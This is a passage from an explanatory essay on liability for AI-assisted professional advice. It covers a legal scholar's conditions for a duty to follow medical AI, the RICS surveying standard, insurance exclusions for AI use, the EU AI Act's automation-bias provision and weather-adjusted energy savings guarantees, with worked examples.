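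Berz objects to inferring a legal duty from a program's better average. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor on a particular patient, and it may do worse for groups that were rare in its training data. She uses a screening test to show that an accuracy figure can be a poor guide to a single result. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a test detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, it flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and 89 of the 990 without. A flagged woman therefore has only about a 9% chance of having cancer, so a doctor who doubts that she has it is usually right.

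In her view, doctors should have a duty to use a program only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues treatment guidance for England's health service) has endorsed it, and its developers have disclosed what they trained and tested it on. Doctors should have a duty to take its advice seriously only if they can also find out why it gave that advice. If these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the advice should have to give a reason other than unease.

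Her last condition is the weakest, because a plausible explanation doesn't make the advice right. In Xu and colleagues' skin cancer experiment, the written explanations persuaded lay people even when the AI was wrong.

Price and colleagues, like Berz, describe what judges should or would probably decide, while the juror experiments measure how ordinary people react. Doctors and their insurers settle most cases by guessing what a jury would do, so the pressure to defer to AI can exist even if no judge changes the standard of care. Tobia and colleagues found that participants' views of what is reasonable followed their views of what most doctors would do, and more doctors use AI every year, so the pressure could also grow without any change in the law.

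### The surveyors' standard and professional insurance

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which regulates surveyors in many countries, put its first standard on AI into effect on March 9, 2026. The standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), covers any AI output that can materially influence a surveyor's service, such as a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

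For each such output, the firm must decide in writing whether it is reliable enough to use. The firm must record the assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, and whether anything could reduce those concerns. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output. If she decides it isn't fit for its purpose, she must tell the client in writing. Firms must also tell clients in advance when and why they will use AI, and the contract must explain how the client can seek redress and whether the client can opt out.

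A firm that produces outputs in bulk, such as thousands of automated valuations, may check random samples instead. The standard sets no sample size, but a small sample can easily miss serious errors. If 2% of the valuations are badly wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 150 has a 5% chance.

The standard doesn't require a surveyor to write down her own figure before seeing the model's, although that step protected radiologists in the juror experiment and lets the client see any disagreement. It also doesn't require firms to give clients the model's past error rate. It applies only to RICS members and firms, so it wouldn't cover the couple's architect.

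*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), by the law firm CMS, explains that the rules matter beyond discipline because judges are likely to use them as a benchmark when a client sues. A missing reliability decision could therefore become evidence of negligence. Missing records can also count against defendants outside surveying. Berz describes an English case in which the court judged a worker's evidence more favorably because the employer had failed to carry out legally required noise assessments. She argues that courts could treat a hospital the same way if it didn't keep its AI's outputs.

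Professional indemnity insurance, known in the United States as malpractice or errors-and-omissions insurance, pays when a client successfully claims that a professional was negligent, and usually covers the legal costs. Because the insurance is based on the duty of reasonable care, policies commonly exclude promises that go beyond that duty. An architect who guarantees that a house will cost no more than $400,000 may have to pay any overrun herself, even if her policy would have covered a careless estimate.

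Coverage under an ordinary policy that doesn't mention AI will generally depend on whether the professional was negligent, whatever tool she used. Some insurers now want to cover less. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional liability and other policies that would end coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. The RICS standard requires firms to state the extent of their insurance for AI use, but only "if available." A client who reads that statement before signing may learn that the prediction is uninsured.

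### The EU provision on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to disregard or override the output, and to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

This part of the Act is not yet in force. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, which under the original Act included most diagnostic software. Organizations that develop or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

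According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the list of stand-alone systems includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A bank's model for deciding whether the couple can repay a loan would be on the list, but a model that estimates the cost of their renovation probably would not.

Teaching people about automation bias may not do much on its own, since it reduced only one of the bias's two forms in the flight simulator. The article also doesn't give an injured client a right to compensation. The EU proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it.

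### Backing a prediction with money

A client can get more than a promise of reasonable care if someone agrees to pay when the prediction is wrong. This is common in energy performance contracts, used mostly for large buildings such as schools and hospitals. A contractor installs new boilers, insulation or controls and guarantees a minimum saving. If the building saves less, the contractor pays the difference. In another version, the contractor pays for the work and takes a share of the savings, so it earns less when the savings fall short.

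Nobody can meter a saving directly, because it is the difference between what the building used and what it would have used without the work. Contractors and clients therefore agree on a baseline before the work starts and adjust it for the weather, often with a formula based on heating degree days, which measure how cold a year was:

saving = (baseline use, adjusted for this year's conditions) − (metered use)

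In an invented example, a contractor guarantees that its work on a school will save 200,000 kWh of gas. The school's old gas bills fit the formula 200,000 + 320 × (degree days), in kilowatt-hours. In the year before the work, there were 2,500 degree days and the school used 1,000,000 kWh. The next winter is milder, with 2,200 degree days, and the school uses 754,000 kWh, a drop of 246,000. But the formula predicts that the old building would have used only 904,000 kWh in such a winter, so the work saved 150,000 kWh. That is 50,000 kWh less than the contractor guaranteed, so if gas costs 6 cents per kWh, it owes the school $3,000. Without the adjustment for weather, the contractor would have appeared to meet its guarantee and paid nothing.

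The contract also has to settle what happens if the school adds a classroom or opens in the evenings. Each change calls for another adjustment, which can cause a dispute. Some contracts avoid this by fixing part of the saving in advance instead of measuring it, which puts the risk for that part back on the client.

A sensible contractor guarantees less than it predicts. Suppose its best prediction is 200,000 kWh, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40,000. If it guarantees the full 200,000, it will owe money in half the years, at an average cost of about $960 a year. If it guarantees 150,000, it will owe money in about one year in ten, at an average cost of about $120 a year. The client can use the gap between the prediction and the guarantee to judge how uncertain the contractor is, which it couldn't do from the prediction alone.

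A guarantee also penalizes overly optimistic predictions. A contractor who had guaranteed the predicted reduction in heat loss in the British retrofit homes would have been liable for a shortfall of two-thirds.

Few professionals make such an offer for a single house. Measuring and reporting costs about as much for a small building as for a medium-sized one, but the savings are much smaller. The measurement is also less reliable, and in the British retrofit homes it often failed to give a plausible result. The couple could also turn up the thermostat once someone else had guaranteed their bill.

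The cost of the renovation is easier to measure but expensive to guarantee. Suppose the model's estimates miss by 15% on average, with no bias. Anyone who promised to pay everything above $412,300 and let the couple keep any underspend would lose an average of about $31,000 per job. That is most of the $40,000 an architect earns if she charges 10% of a $400,000 budget. She also doesn't control the builder's prices, her insurance probably excludes the promise, and she has too few jobs a year for good results to offset one very large overrun.

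Guarantees can also change which clients a professional accepts. Lawyers who are paid a share of the winnings lose money when they misjudge a case, so they turn down weak ones. A surgeon who had to refund every failed operation would have the same reason to avoid the sickest patients.

The architect could agree to give up a smaller amount, such as $5,000 of her fee, if the final bill exceeds $440,000 and the couple haven't changed the plans. The $5,000 wouldn't cover a serious overrun, but an architect who expected one would be unlikely to agree to those terms.
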